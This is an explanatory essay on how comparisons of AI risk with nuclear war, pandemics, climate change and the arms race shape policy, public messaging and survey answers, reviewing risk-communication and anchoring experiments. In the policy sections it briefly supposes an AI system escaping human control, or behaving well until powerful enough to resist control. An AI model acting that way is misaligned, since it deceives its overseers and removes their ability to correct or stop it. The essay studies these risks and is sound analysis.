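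Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking, which they blame for some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race. They point to disruption already under way, including disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that make it harder for people to agree on what is real.

The two comparisons suggest different precautions. A government that fears a sudden attack will concentrate on preventing one event, perhaps by restricting who can build the most powerful systems. One that fears a slow chain of failures has more reason to protect elections, food supplies and power grids, and to watch for early signs of trouble. It might also act sooner, since it wouldn't be waiting for one unmistakable disaster.

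The harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack list are far smaller than an AI catastrophe. Polarisation could contribute to one, for example by making it harder for governments to respond to a crisis, but anyone who claims this would have to explain each step from polarisation to mass death. A system that escaped human control might act quickly, which would make nuclear war the closer comparison. And the best way to avoid a nuclear winter is to avoid nuclear war, so even the nuclear winter analogy doesn't remove the need to prevent a sudden disaster.

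### Pandemics and climate change

Comparisons with pandemics and climate change have had less influence on detailed proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe, but each suggests its own set of policies.

| Comparison | Policies it suggests for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Inspections, limits on chips, deterrence | Software is easy to copy and has many peaceful uses |
| Pandemics | Safety reviews of risky research, monitoring of incidents, emergency plans | A catastrophe might not start with small, visible outbreaks |
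| Climate change | Scientific panels, limits on a measurable quantity | Nothing measures AI risk as well as tonnes of carbon dioxide measure emissions |

Klyman and Piliero draw on the rules for dangerous biological research. Scientists who make a lethal pathogen more infectious to study it face strict safety requirements, and developers of advanced AI could face similar ones. A company would assess a system's risks in a secure facility before releasing it. They also mention the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no global inspection agency. A similar treaty for AI may suit countries that would never admit inspectors, though a treaty without inspectors is also easier to break.

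Public health offers a second set of ideas, about what to do once something has gone wrong. Doctors report unusual infections so that officials can respond before a disease spreads, and AI companies could report dangerous behaviour in the same way. Governments could also prepare for the failure of important AI systems, just as they stockpile vaccines and masks. These measures would help most if an AI catastrophe built up from smaller incidents, and much less if a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist control.

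The usual model from climate policy is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review research for governments. Hatz lists it among the institutions that scholars have considered for AI. It doesn't inspect factories or punish polluters, so it could not replace the IAEA. But if governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, a trusted summary of the evidence from a similar panel might bring them closer to accepting inspections later.

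Climate policy also sets emissions targets. An equivalent for AI would have to limit something measurable, most obviously computing power. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, but a given amount of computing might produce a harmless weather model or a dangerous general-purpose system. Better training methods would also let developers build a more capable system without exceeding the limit. A computing target could still slow progress, but officials would have to revise it often.

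### The arms race comparison in 2026

Much of the 2026 debate about how fast to develop AI compares it to the Cold War arms race, and this comparison can lead to opposite policies. A government that believes it is losing a race may spend more and drop safety checks, while one that remembers how dangerous the nuclear arms race became may try to negotiate limits.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) accepts that an AI arms race is under way and warns about its effects. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The phrase suggests that the United States should respond as it did then, by spending heavily to catch up. The same article describes how Americans in the 1950s mistakenly came to believe that the Soviet Union had many more bombers than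 they did, and later many more missiles. These beliefs contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

This kind of mistake could be easier to make with AI. Spies could try to count missiles, but knowing the size of a rival's data centres doesn't show how good its models are or how well they would perform in a war. The article also argues that leaders may tolerate a smaller gap in AI than in weapons. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 but remained a serious threat. China deters the United States with roughly 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700, or about 16 percent as many. A government that expects the leader in AI to win everything would feel far less secure with that share of its rival's capability.

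Other writers question whether the comparison fits. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole isn't an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons, although countries may race to build military AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that, at least in public, China doesn't obviously talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The paper cites several critics of the race framing, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, who has accused American hawks of manufacturing the race.

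Believing that AI development is an arms race could make it more like one. If American officials speed up development because they think China is racing, Chinese officials may see the extra spending and speed up too. A poor analogy for nuclear strategy or public health would at worst lead to bad policy, but one for a rival's intentions can change those intentions, and then the evidence will seem to support it.

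Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, give another reason not to copy remedies directly from the nuclear arms race. Their model combines features of arms races and of competition between inventors, in which being first brings a large reward. In this model, spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because developers who feel safer may release immature systems sooner. The danger is also greater when competitors are closely matched, whereas nuclear strategists often hoped that a balance between rivals would keep the peace.

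### Does the comparison change support for AI policy?

In the closest experiment, from GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans read one of several short messages about the arms race, or none, before answering questions about military AI and cooperation with China. Most of the messages made little difference. One reduced support for more U.S. investment in military AI by 27 percent, and people who read it were more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible. So a short text can change support for at least one AI policy. But the experiment compared different arguments about competition with China, not the same argument with and without a historical analogy.

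More recent experiments have varied features other than analogies. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), people read articles about one of two kinds of AI system, in language that either did or didn't make the system sound human. Another group read articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check whether a single reading session could change people's views at all. Those articles differ from the others in far more than their comparisons, so even a large change in that group's views wouldn't show that an analogy had caused it.

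*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries rated their support for hypothetical sets of AI rules whose features varied at random. Even the less popular options averaged more than 4 out of 7. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it, but political ideology made no clear difference. The experiment varied the rules but not the reasons given for them, so it can't show whether reading about nuclear weapons would make people want stricter inspections.

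Research on climate change gives some reason to expect analogies to affect policy views. Shulman et al. (2025) cite an experiment by Raimi and colleagues in which comparing climate change with a disease strengthened people's belief that climate change needed mitigation. Shulman and colleagues also warn that sceptical audiences may reject an analogy by pointing to differences between the cases. Some people who disagreed with the CAIS statement made a similar objection to placing AI beside nuclear war.

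Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to read a comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, a pandemic or climate change and then asks which policies they want. A general question about regulation might miss the effect, since support is already high. If analogies steer people toward particular remedies, the nuclear comparison should increase support for inspections, the pandemic comparison for emergency planning and the climate comparison for scientific panels. If all three raised support for every policy equally, people would probably be reacting to the seriousness of the comparison rather than to the remedy it suggests.

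## Risk comparisons in public messages

People also use comparisons to tell the public how large a risk is. A factory manager might tell neighbours that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than driving, while a campaigner might warn people that they are more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash. Such comparisons may help listeners grasp an unfamiliar number, but they may also frighten them or make them suspect manipulation. Most experiments on these reactions concern chemicals and radiation, and only a few concern AI.

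### Guidelines for factory managers

The best-known advice comes from a manual for managers of chemical plants, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988). Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, later recalled that the client had mostly wanted the appendices, which included tables of comparisons, and that the three authors wrote the rest to soften them. The chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* sorts comparisons into five ranks, starting with those that people living near a plant should find most acceptable:

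| Rank | What the manager compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times, with an official standard, or as different experts estimate it | The risk is 40 percent lower than before the plant installed new filters |
| 2 | Acting with not acting, two solutions, or the same risk in two places | The local problem is one-fifth as serious as Denver's |
| 3 | Average with peak risk, or one cause of an illness with all its causes | Emissions would raise the town's yearly lung cancer cases from 500 to 500.15 |
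| 4 | The risk with its costs or benefits, or with another specific cause of the same illness | Emissions cause far less lung cancer than natural radon |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | Emissions are less dangerous than driving to this meeting |

The ranking reflects how much the person making a comparison seems to be deciding for others which risks they should accept. A manager who compares emissions with driving seems to imply that anyone who drives has no right to complain. But people choose to drive and feel in control of the car, whereas they have no say over what a factory releases. According to the manual, a comparison with peanut butter, which can contain traces of a natural carcinogen, may be even worse, because parents who don't think of it as dangerous will feel patronised.

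The CAIS statement would fall into the manual's fifth rank because it compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It would be one of the better comparisons in that rank, since all three dangers could kill huge numbers of people and an individual can do little to control them. The manual also dealt mainly with companies trying to reassure people, while the statement's signatories wanted to raise concern.

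### Tests of the ranking

Covello and colleagues based their ranking on experience, and experiments have not supported it. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan and colleagues asked four groups of people to judge 14 of the manual's example statements. Participants imagined advising a friend who managed a chemical plant and had to explain its risks to the town, then rated each statement on seven measures, such as how clear and reassuring it was. None of the seven ratings correlated with the manual's ranking.

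Slovic and Covello, who had co-written the manual, replied with Kraus in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They were surprised that people had rated the comparison of unrelated risks fairly well, but pointed out that it was worded unusually modestly, as a way to put the risk in context and not as a reason to accept it. They also expected such comparisons to do worse where residents were angry or distrustful.

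Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's environmental agency, tested both objections. For *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003), he gave more than 200 residents either the original story or one about a town in conflict with a manager they didn't know. Ratings didn't match the manual's ranking for either version, or among people who said the story had made them angry. In *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (2004), some of the 303 participants read comparisons that ended by saying the factory's risks should be acceptable to them. The added sentence didn't lower their ratings of the comparisons, but people who read it with the conflict story found the factory's risk less acceptable than people who read the calm story.

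People reacted differently when they discussed comparisons aloud. *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson, 2003) describes two focus groups with 22 people, who disliked comparisons of industrial pollution with smoking or driving. They wanted comparisons that would help them make their own decisions, such as whether to drink tap or bottled water. Johnson suggests, on anecdotal evidence, that people may tolerate an unrelated comparison better on paper than in a meeting. Sandman has conceded that later research contradicts some of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he stands by its warning about the worst comparisons. That warning may well be right even though the full ranking isn't, because nobody in these experiments faced a real plant manager in a crowded hall.

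### Feeling informed and being informed

Whether people like a comparison is a separate question from whether it changes what they think. In their reply to Roth and colleagues, Slovic, Kraus and Covello also reported an experiment in which 117 people acted as jurors in a case against a company accused of exposing a school to unreasonable risk from its asbestos insulation. The researchers told all the jurors that three years at the school raised a pupil's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million, or about one death for every 4,300 schools of 1,000 pupils.

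Some jurors also saw a table of other lifetime risks, which listed 11 deaths per million from regularly eating peanut butter and 88,000 from 20 years of smoking. A third group saw the table and then read an expert's criticism of it. The expert argued that accepting one risk doesn't oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, particularly on behalf of children who have no choice.

| What jurors saw | Average perceived risk, from 1 to 7 | Found the company guilty |
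|---|---|---|
| The risk figure alone | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure and the comparisons | 2.48 | 30% |
| The figure, the comparisons and the criticism | 3.53 | 52% |

The first row shows why a speaker might want a comparison. Without one, a risk of less than one in a million seemed almost moderate. But the expert's criticism cancelled the comparison's whole effect. This was partly reasonable, because the expert also questioned whether an average asbestos reading reflected the worst days.

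Johnson repeated the experiment in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* (2002) and found that the comparisons and the criticism had the same effects, but much weaker ones. People's general beliefs, such as whether they thought contact with a carcinogen usually leads to cancer, mattered more. The criticism had less effect when the company's expert had already raised and answered it. If this carries over to AI, someone who compares AI with nuclear war should expect critics to attack the comparison, and might do better to mention the obvious differences first.

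A much larger study in Japan tested what people understood. For *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides*, Murakami, Nakatani and Oki (2016) surveyed 9,249 people nearly five years after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Each person read the dose of radioactive caesium that people in their prefecture received from food. Most also read other information, such as the official limit, the dose from a flight to New York or the cancer risk from smoking.

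Every addition made people more likely to say they intuitively understood the risk. The comparison with smoking had the largest effect, tripling the odds. To check whether people had understood, Murakami and colleagues asked how the yearly risk of dying from the caesium compared with that of dying in a traffic accident. The correct answer was about one-thousandth. Only one of the 14 versions with additional information clearly improved people's answers. It combined the comparison with smoking with a figure for the cancer risk from the caesium, and raised the odds of a correct answer by 55 percent. Each part on its own had almost no effect on those odds.

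People often felt better informed when they were not. The most successful version included a comparison with smoking, which the 1988 guidelines place in the fifth rank, and none of the comparisons clearly made people more likely to reject the information as inaccurate. Comparing doses with those in other prefectures, which the guidelines place in the second rank, made people more likely to think the risk was large. Trust mattered more than any comparison, since people who trusted the central government had about twice the odds of accepting the risk. The 2021 report *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* also treats trust in the source as decisive, and warns that a comparison can backfire if it seems to trivialise people's concerns.

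Nobody has run the equivalent test for AI. A reader who hears that AI belongs alongside nuclear war may similarly feel they now know how dangerous it is, without being any better able to estimate how likely or severe a catastrophe would be.

### COVID-19 and influenza

In March 2020, President Trump played down COVID-19 by pointing to deaths from seasonal flu, while Anthony Fauci, a leading government scientist, used the same comparison to warn Congress that COVID-19 was ten times as lethal. That month, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked 6,534 American adults which diseases came to mind when they thought of COVID-19. Seasonal flu was the most common answer, at 59 percent, according to the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute.

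The survey shows how quickly people related a new disease to a familiar one. It doesn't show that thinking of flu made anyone less careful, because the researchers didn't assign comparisons at random, and people who already doubted the danger may have been more likely to think of flu.

Sandman's *How to Do Risk Comparisons* (2004) gives a reason a risk comparison can mislead even when its numbers are right. A disease can endanger individuals now, endanger hospitals or the economy later, and frighten people whether or not it is dangerous, but a comparison normally covers only one of these. In early March 2020, flu had killed more Americans that winter than COVID-19 had, but that was a poor guide to the following months. Similarly, pandemics and nuclear weapons have killed far more people than AI has, so comparing deaths to date would make AI look minor whatever its future risk.

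### Extinction and car crashes

In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues), the Global Priorities Project, a British research group, suggested that an extinction event was more than five times as likely as a car crash to kill a typical person. *The Atlantic* built an article around the claim, and other outlets repeated it.

The calculation needs only two numbers. The report took a 0.1 percent yearly chance of human extinction from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change. *The Atlantic* put the yearly chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 9,395, or about 0.0106 percent:

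0.1% ÷ 0.0106% ≈ 9.4

By these figures, extinction is more than nine times as likely. The report's ratio may be lower because it uses worldwide road deaths, which are more common per person than those in the United States.

Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die*, gave the lifetime risk of a fatal crash as 1 in 120. Geier converted this to 1.2 percent, but it is about 0.8 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent adds up to about 7.5 percent over the same 78-year lifetime, or about nine times the risk of a fatal crash.

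The arithmetic was sound, but Sandman (2016) explains in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* that the Stern Review had assumed the 0.1 percent figure rather than estimating it, for use in a model that weighed the interests of future generations. The report said in its main text that the review had "suggested" the figure, but called it an "estimate" in a large summary quotation. *The Atlantic* then treated it as an established estimate. After a critic on Tumblr traced the mistake, the Global Priorities Project published a correction that linked to the critic's post. *The Atlantic* also revised its article, but its correction misstated the figure as a ".01 chance", which is ten times too high.

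The definitions also differed. The Stern figure was for the death of everyone, but the report defined a global catastrophe as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Sandman notes that the broader kind of event must be more likely. But any one person is also less likely to die if it happens. If an event that killed exactly a tenth of humanity had a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, a typical person's yearly chance of dying in it would be 0.01 percent, about the same as in a car crash.

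The 2022 forecasting tournament provides estimates to replace the assumption. The median superforecaster gave extinction from any cause a 1 percent chance by 2100, and the median expert gave it 6 percent. For an American who would otherwise live to 2100, extinction would be slightly more likely than a fatal crash by the superforecasters' estimate and about seven times as likely by the experts'. Extinction from AI alone would be about half as likely as a fatal crash according to the superforecasters, and between three and four times as likely according to the AI experts. A single ratio doesn't show that the crash figure comes from counting deaths while the extinction figures come from judgment.

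### Why the numbers may not persuade

Sandman argues that even a correct figure would have persuaded few people. In his view people seldom become upset because they have judged a risk to be serious. More often they judge it serious because it upsets them, a reaction he calls outrage. An extinction event should provoke plenty of outrage, since it is catastrophic, unfamiliar and memorable. But he sees five obstacles:

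- People who find the prospect unbearable may refuse to think about it, and more warnings will make this worse.
- They may believe that nothing can prevent it, or that nothing they do will help.
- They don't feel personally responsible, as they do when they drive.
- They may treat a very unlikely event as impossible.
- They may dislike the proposed precautions more than they fear the disaster. Sandman recalls Americans in the 1980s who feared Soviet domination more than nuclear war, and suggests that the promised benefits of AI make people reluctant to consider an AI takeover.

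A comparison with car crashes addresses only the fourth of these, using a number that people can easily dismiss. Statistics may have little effect even on how people drive. Sandman has seen data in which people correctly rank crashes among their biggest risks, yet many still drive carelessly. He thinks seat belts caught on mainly because of fines, habit and children who complained when their parents didn't buckle up.

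Sandman also says that people who are torn between how terrible a disaster would be and how unlikely it is tend to supply whichever half the speaker leaves out. To worry them, he recommends stressing that the disaster is unlikely, so that they remind themselves how terrible it would be. This seems to conflict with the research on anchors, in which a low figure pulls people's estimates down, but someone might lower their estimate and still become more worried. He bases this advice on four decades as a consultant, mostly for clients who wanted the public to be less upset, and the article doesn't report a test of it on extinction.

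### Attention, belief and action on AI

A message about AI can attract attention without changing people's beliefs, or change their beliefs without leading them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues used Google searches as a rough measure of attention. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the CAIS statement appeared, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with news about a teenager who had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Google scales such charts to their highest point, so "near zero" may only mean low relative to that peak. The researchers call search data a limited guide to lasting public interest.

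An early experiment on attitudes toward AI had weak results. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Some read a "Pandora's box" message, which mentioned that AI could "spell the end of humanity". Others read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and the rest read both messages or neither.

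On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.41 among people who read the frightening message, 2.59 among those who read the hopeful one and 2.50 among those who read neither. Only the frightening and hopeful groups differed significantly, by 0.17 standard deviations, so the average person who read the hopeful message supported AI more than about 57 percent of those who read the frightening one did. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening message came with pictures of murderous robots from films. The message was a single sentence and didn't compare AI with another disaster, and people have since learned far more about AI, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would react now.

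Hoes and Gilardi's experiments at the University of Zurich are better evidence on belief. Existential headlines raised belief in the danger without reliably reducing concern about present harms. The university's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that people were much more worried about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses, even after reading about existential threats. Campaigners who warn of extinction therefore needn't fear distracting people from those problems, but people may still care more about them than about extinction.

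Trippenbach and colleagues came closest to measuring action by asking Americans which messages would make them do something such as sign a petition. They tested three messages on each of six themes. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test measured what people expected to do, without requiring them to sign anything. The scores are only relative and don't show what people would want done. Someone who signs a petition to protect children from chatbots hasn't asked for safeguards against an AI catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that such campaigns will lead to wider measures, such as safety tests before release, but accept that they might lead only to age limits.

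The researchers also had a stake in the result. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group, and the paper argues for campaigning on everyday harms before presenting the test as confirmation. Its explanations for why existential messages are weak, such as people's wish to avoid reminders of death, come from research on other subjects. The result could easily be right, but a test by a group that favours extinction warnings would be a useful check.

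Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. But they compared themes, along with tactics such as storytelling and appeals to consensus, and didn't test the same warning with and without a reference to nuclear war. Their results therefore don't show whether naming another disaster makes a warning more effective.

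### Whether to compare AI with another disaster

The best argument for a comparison is that it conveys scale quickly. When a speaker mentions nuclear war, the audience understands at once that the risk is mass death and not, say, a biased hiring program. A longer explanation would be more precise, but fewer people would read it. The experiments since the 1988 guidelines give little reason to expect that most readers will resent this sort of comparison, although the guidelines might seem to forbid it.

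The argument against using comparisons is that they may mislead readers. Someone who learns that smallpox is like chickenpox may understand how it spreads but wrongly assume that it mostly affects children. Similarly, a comparison to nuclear war may lead readers to assume that an AI catastrophe would be a deliberate attack, or that AI needs a kind of institution that suits uranium better than software. Readers may also reject the comparison outright, as some people did with the CAIS statement.

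A writer could instead use the kinds of comparison that the manual ranked highest. For example, quoting both the superforecasters' and the AI experts' estimates of the same risk would show readers how uncertain that risk is. If regulators set a limit on acceptable risk, developers could compare their systems' risk with it. But nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI catastrophe the way engineers measure emissions, so that comparison would depend on how accurate the forecasts were.

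The manual tells managers to admit their interest in the outcome and to point people to independent sources, and this advice about trust also applies to AI. The heads of several AI companies signed the CAIS statement, and a suspicious reader may wonder whether they wanted to make their products sound powerful.

Johnson's studies in New Jersey suggest giving less space to the comparison. Residents cared far more about what the authorities were doing to reduce a risk than about its size, and they responded especially well to promises to keep looking for ways to reduce it. If people respond to AI risk in the same way, a warning that mentions nuclear war in a sentence and then explains how governments could test dangerous systems may work better than one that devotes a page to the comparison. It would also give an answer to readers who think nothing can be done.

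## Designing surveys that reveal or limit the effect

Pollsters usually want to know what people already think. They can try to keep a number or a named disaster from influencing answers, or vary the wording at random and measure how much the answers change. Most research on preventing this influence concerns numerical anchors in judgments of prices, weights and other everyday quantities. No published test appears to have used an AI catastrophe.

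### Warnings and payment

Warning people is the simplest remedy, but it may not work. Wilson and colleagues asked 408 students how many doctors the local phone book listed. Students who had seen no number beforehand gave an average of 219. The others first copied down a large ID number. Some of them also read a warning that large numbers tend to raise people's answers and that they should try to avoid this. The warned groups still averaged between 487 and 539, and none differed significantly from the students who saw the ID number without a warning.

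Students who read the false claim that a large number would lower their answers averaged 641. So people try to correct for an anchor, but they have to guess how much to adjust, and they rely on their beliefs about which way it moved their answers. In a survey on AI, a person who reads that a mention of nuclear war may have exaggerated their fear of AI will probably lower their estimate, even if the mention had made AI seem milder.

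*When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* argues that anchors people think of themselves work differently from anchors that someone else supplies. If so, warnings and payment would be more likely to help when people supply their own anchor, such as when they judge AI by starting from their own estimate for nuclear war. But Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022), in *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, ran three replications with 653 people and found no evidence that warnings reduced either kind of anchoring.

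Paying for accuracy doesn't seem to help much either. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, ran experiments with 1,236 students in Nairobi, some of whom estimated quantities such as the number of minutes sunlight takes to reach Jupiter. Each student first compared the answer with an anchor, a number near 20 or 80 that depended on their phone number and year of birth. Each extra point on the anchor raised estimates by 0.49 points when a correct answer could earn $1.30, and by about 0.51 points when it could earn $130, more than a month's income for the typical student. The larger prize did make students spend about a quarter longer on each question. Given the margin of error, it may have reduced anchoring modestly, but it did not eliminate it.

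Unlike *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, *Anchoring in economics* found no discernible difference in anchoring between studies that paid participants and those that didn't. Studies that pay may differ from the rest in other ways, so a direct test is more convincing. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, found that payment had little or no effect. A page break between the anchor and the estimate also did little, so a pollster can't rely on moving the AI question to the next screen to limit anchoring. Payment is also of limited use in questions about extinction, because nobody could be paid for predicting it correctly.

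### Arguments against the anchor

Asking people to argue against the anchor has worked better, at least for prices. If an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, asking for facts that don't fit should restore some balance. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter showed each of them a ten-year-old Opel, said he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked what it was worth. He asked half of them for arguments against his price before they answered.

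| | Average estimate after 2,800 | Average estimate after 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objections requested | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Objections requested | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

The objections cut the gap by two-thirds. But each average comes from only 15 people, so the true reduction could be much smaller.

A second experiment by Mussweiler and Strack is closer to a survey on AI because it concerned probabilities. In it, 31 students considered the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, first comparing it with 20 or 80 percent and then estimating it. They also answered a similar question about an opposition politician. Some students first listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it wouldn't, and the rest listed none. Students gave higher estimates after listing reasons for the event and lower ones after listing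 reasons against it, but the gap between estimates made after the high and low anchors didn't shrink significantly.

Asking everyone in a survey for reasons why AI won't cause a catastrophe would probably lower all the estimates without removing an anchor's influence. To remove that influence, the pollster would have to ask people who had seen a high figure why it was too high, and people who had seen a low one why it was too low. Even that can overcorrect. In the Kohl experiment, students who argued against the high anchor gave lower estimates, on average, than those who argued against the low one.

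Chapman and Johnson had more success. They asked people whether a Republican's chance of winning the next presidential election was above or below the last two digits of their social security number. The digits influenced estimates unless people had first listed a reason that went against the anchor. The method has had one success and one failure, both in small experiments on elections, so it's hard to say how well it would work for AI.

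### Adding a second number

*Anchoring and Adjustment* recommends imagining a second value that is equally extreme in the opposite direction. Lawyers do something similar when they answer a large damages claim with a small offer. In *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor*, Campbell, Chao and colleagues (2016) showed mock jurors a short malpractice trial in which the patient's lawyer demanded $250,000 or $5 million for losses such as pain and suffering. The defence ignored the demand, attacked it as outrageous, or suggested $50,000.

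ALFA International's *Anchors Away* (2026), a seminar paper for defence lawyers, reports that the $50,000 counter-offer reduced awards by 43 percent compared with ignoring the demand, and by 76 percent compared with attacking it without offering another figure. The paper also cites an earlier study in which a counter-offer made no difference. If the reported reductions carry over to AI, a critic who calls a published 20 percent estimate absurd may weaken it less than one who offers a different number.

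The second number is also an anchor, so a lower award isn't necessarily fairer. *How Multiple Anchors Affect Judgment* reports that a second, moderate number can reverse the usual effect. People who saw it beside an extremely high anchor gave lower estimates than people who saw it beside a moderately high one, apparently because they relied more on the second number when the first was extreme.

Anchoring fell most when people were given reference points before they saw the anchor. In *Variations on anchoring*, Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019) had 388 people estimate quantities such as the weight of a donkey after estimating the weight of an elephant or a fox. Starting with the larger animal rather than the smaller one raised estimates by 0.247 standard deviations. When people had first imagined both animals' weights on a scale, the difference was 0.044, about 80 percent smaller.

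In the same study, comparing the donkey with an elephant or a fox had no detectable effect on people's answers when they didn't estimate the other animal's weight. According to the scale distortion theory, mentioning nuclear war without giving a number should also have no effect, but nuclear war arouses feelings that an elephant does not, so the result may not carry over.

A pollster could ask people to place a common event and a very rare one on a scale before they estimate the risk from AI. The order is obvious for animal weights, since a donkey weighs more than a fox and less than an elephant, but nobody knows which familiar risks are more or less likely than extinction from AI. The forecasting tournament's public survey gave examples as reference points, and these may have caused most of the drop in its estimates.

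### Asking about very small chances

When the Forecasting Research Institute invited ideas for studying low probabilities, one reader suggested asking for an order of magnitude first. Respondents would say whether the chance was between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, then narrow the range. This gives someone who thinks the chance is one in a million as much room to answer as someone who thinks it is 1 in 20, and neither needs to know how common a familiar risk is, such as death by lightning.

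The list of ranges could still influence the answer. Suppose one list runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 and another from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion. Someone who tends to pick the middle would say about 1 in 300 with the first list and about 1 in 300,000 with the second. A pollster could assign lists of different lengths at random and publish the answers from each. If the two sets of answers differed by a factor of 1,000, readers would know not to trust either set.

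The same reader proposed showing people what their answers imply. Someone who gives extinction from any biological cause a 1 percent chance, and extinction from a natural pandemic 0.8 percent, would learn that they had attributed 80 percent of the biological risk to nature. They could then revise either number. A similar check works across hazards, provided the list covers every cause:

largest estimate for one cause ≤ estimate for all causes ≤ sum of the estimates for each cause

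A person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 4 percent from AI, 1 percent from nuclear war and 2 percent from everything else should put the total risk between 4 and 7 percent. A total of 3 percent would be a mistake whatever the true risks are.

Consistency checks can't show whether the answers are all too high or all too low. In the tournament's public survey, the college graduates' median answers passed the check both times, although the later ones were hundreds of thousands of times lower. The check also makes people think about other hazards, so pollsters should ask about AI first and keep both the original and revised answers.

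Randomly assigning people to answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples, would show how much the format and the examples each contributed to the drop in that survey. Suppose the median estimate for AI was 1 in 50 with percentages and no examples, 1 in 10,000 with percentages and examples, and 1 in 1,000 with odds and no examples. The examples would have lowered the estimate 200-fold and the odds format 20-fold. Together they would lower it 4,000-fold if they worked independently. If the estimate fell 600,000-fold in the group with both, as it did in the public survey, combining them must have added another factor of 150.

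### Recent work on expert estimates

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested stepwise questions or consistency checks on extinction from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a different safeguard, a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts first estimate each number alone and write down their reasons, then discuss where they disagree. In the standard procedure, they give the lowest and highest plausible values for each number, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value.

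When experts first work alone, they can't be influenced by one another's estimates, but a figure in the briefing they all read can still anchor them. Asking them for a range is meant to reduce overconfidence, which is a separate problem, but it might also reduce anchoring because it makes them consider both high and low values.

Another check is the accuracy of past forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so their scores give little reason to prefer one group's estimate of extinction risk to the other's. Accuracy on near-term questions also doesn't show that a survey format produces sensible answers about one-in-a-million chances.

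*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, discusses the cost and scarcity of experts who understand both AI and the harms it might cause. The report considers it promising that language models playing experts have produced estimates that correlate highly with those of real experts. But correlation is the wrong test for anchoring, because it would be perfect even if every simulated estimate were exactly ten times the human one.

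### An experiment on the CAIS statement

A single survey could show whether naming another disaster changes how people judge AI. Researchers would randomly divide respondents into five groups. One would read only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The others would read the same sentence followed by "alongside other societal-scale risks such as" and one hazard: nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or power cuts. Power cuts, a mild hazard, are included to test whether any comparison at all has an effect. Nobody would see the names of the original statement's signatories.

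Everyone would say whether they agreed, but agreement alone couldn't answer the question, because the sentences make different claims. Putting AI alongside power cuts demands less than putting it alongside nuclear war, so more people might agree without being any more worried. Researchers would therefore also ask everyone identically worded questions about probability, severity and priority:

- For probability, people would estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, all in the same format.
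- For severity, they would rate how bad a major AI disaster would probably be and estimate how many people it would kill, in case naming nuclear war changes how they use the rating scale.
- For priority, they would divide an imaginary budget between AI and a fixed set of other problems.

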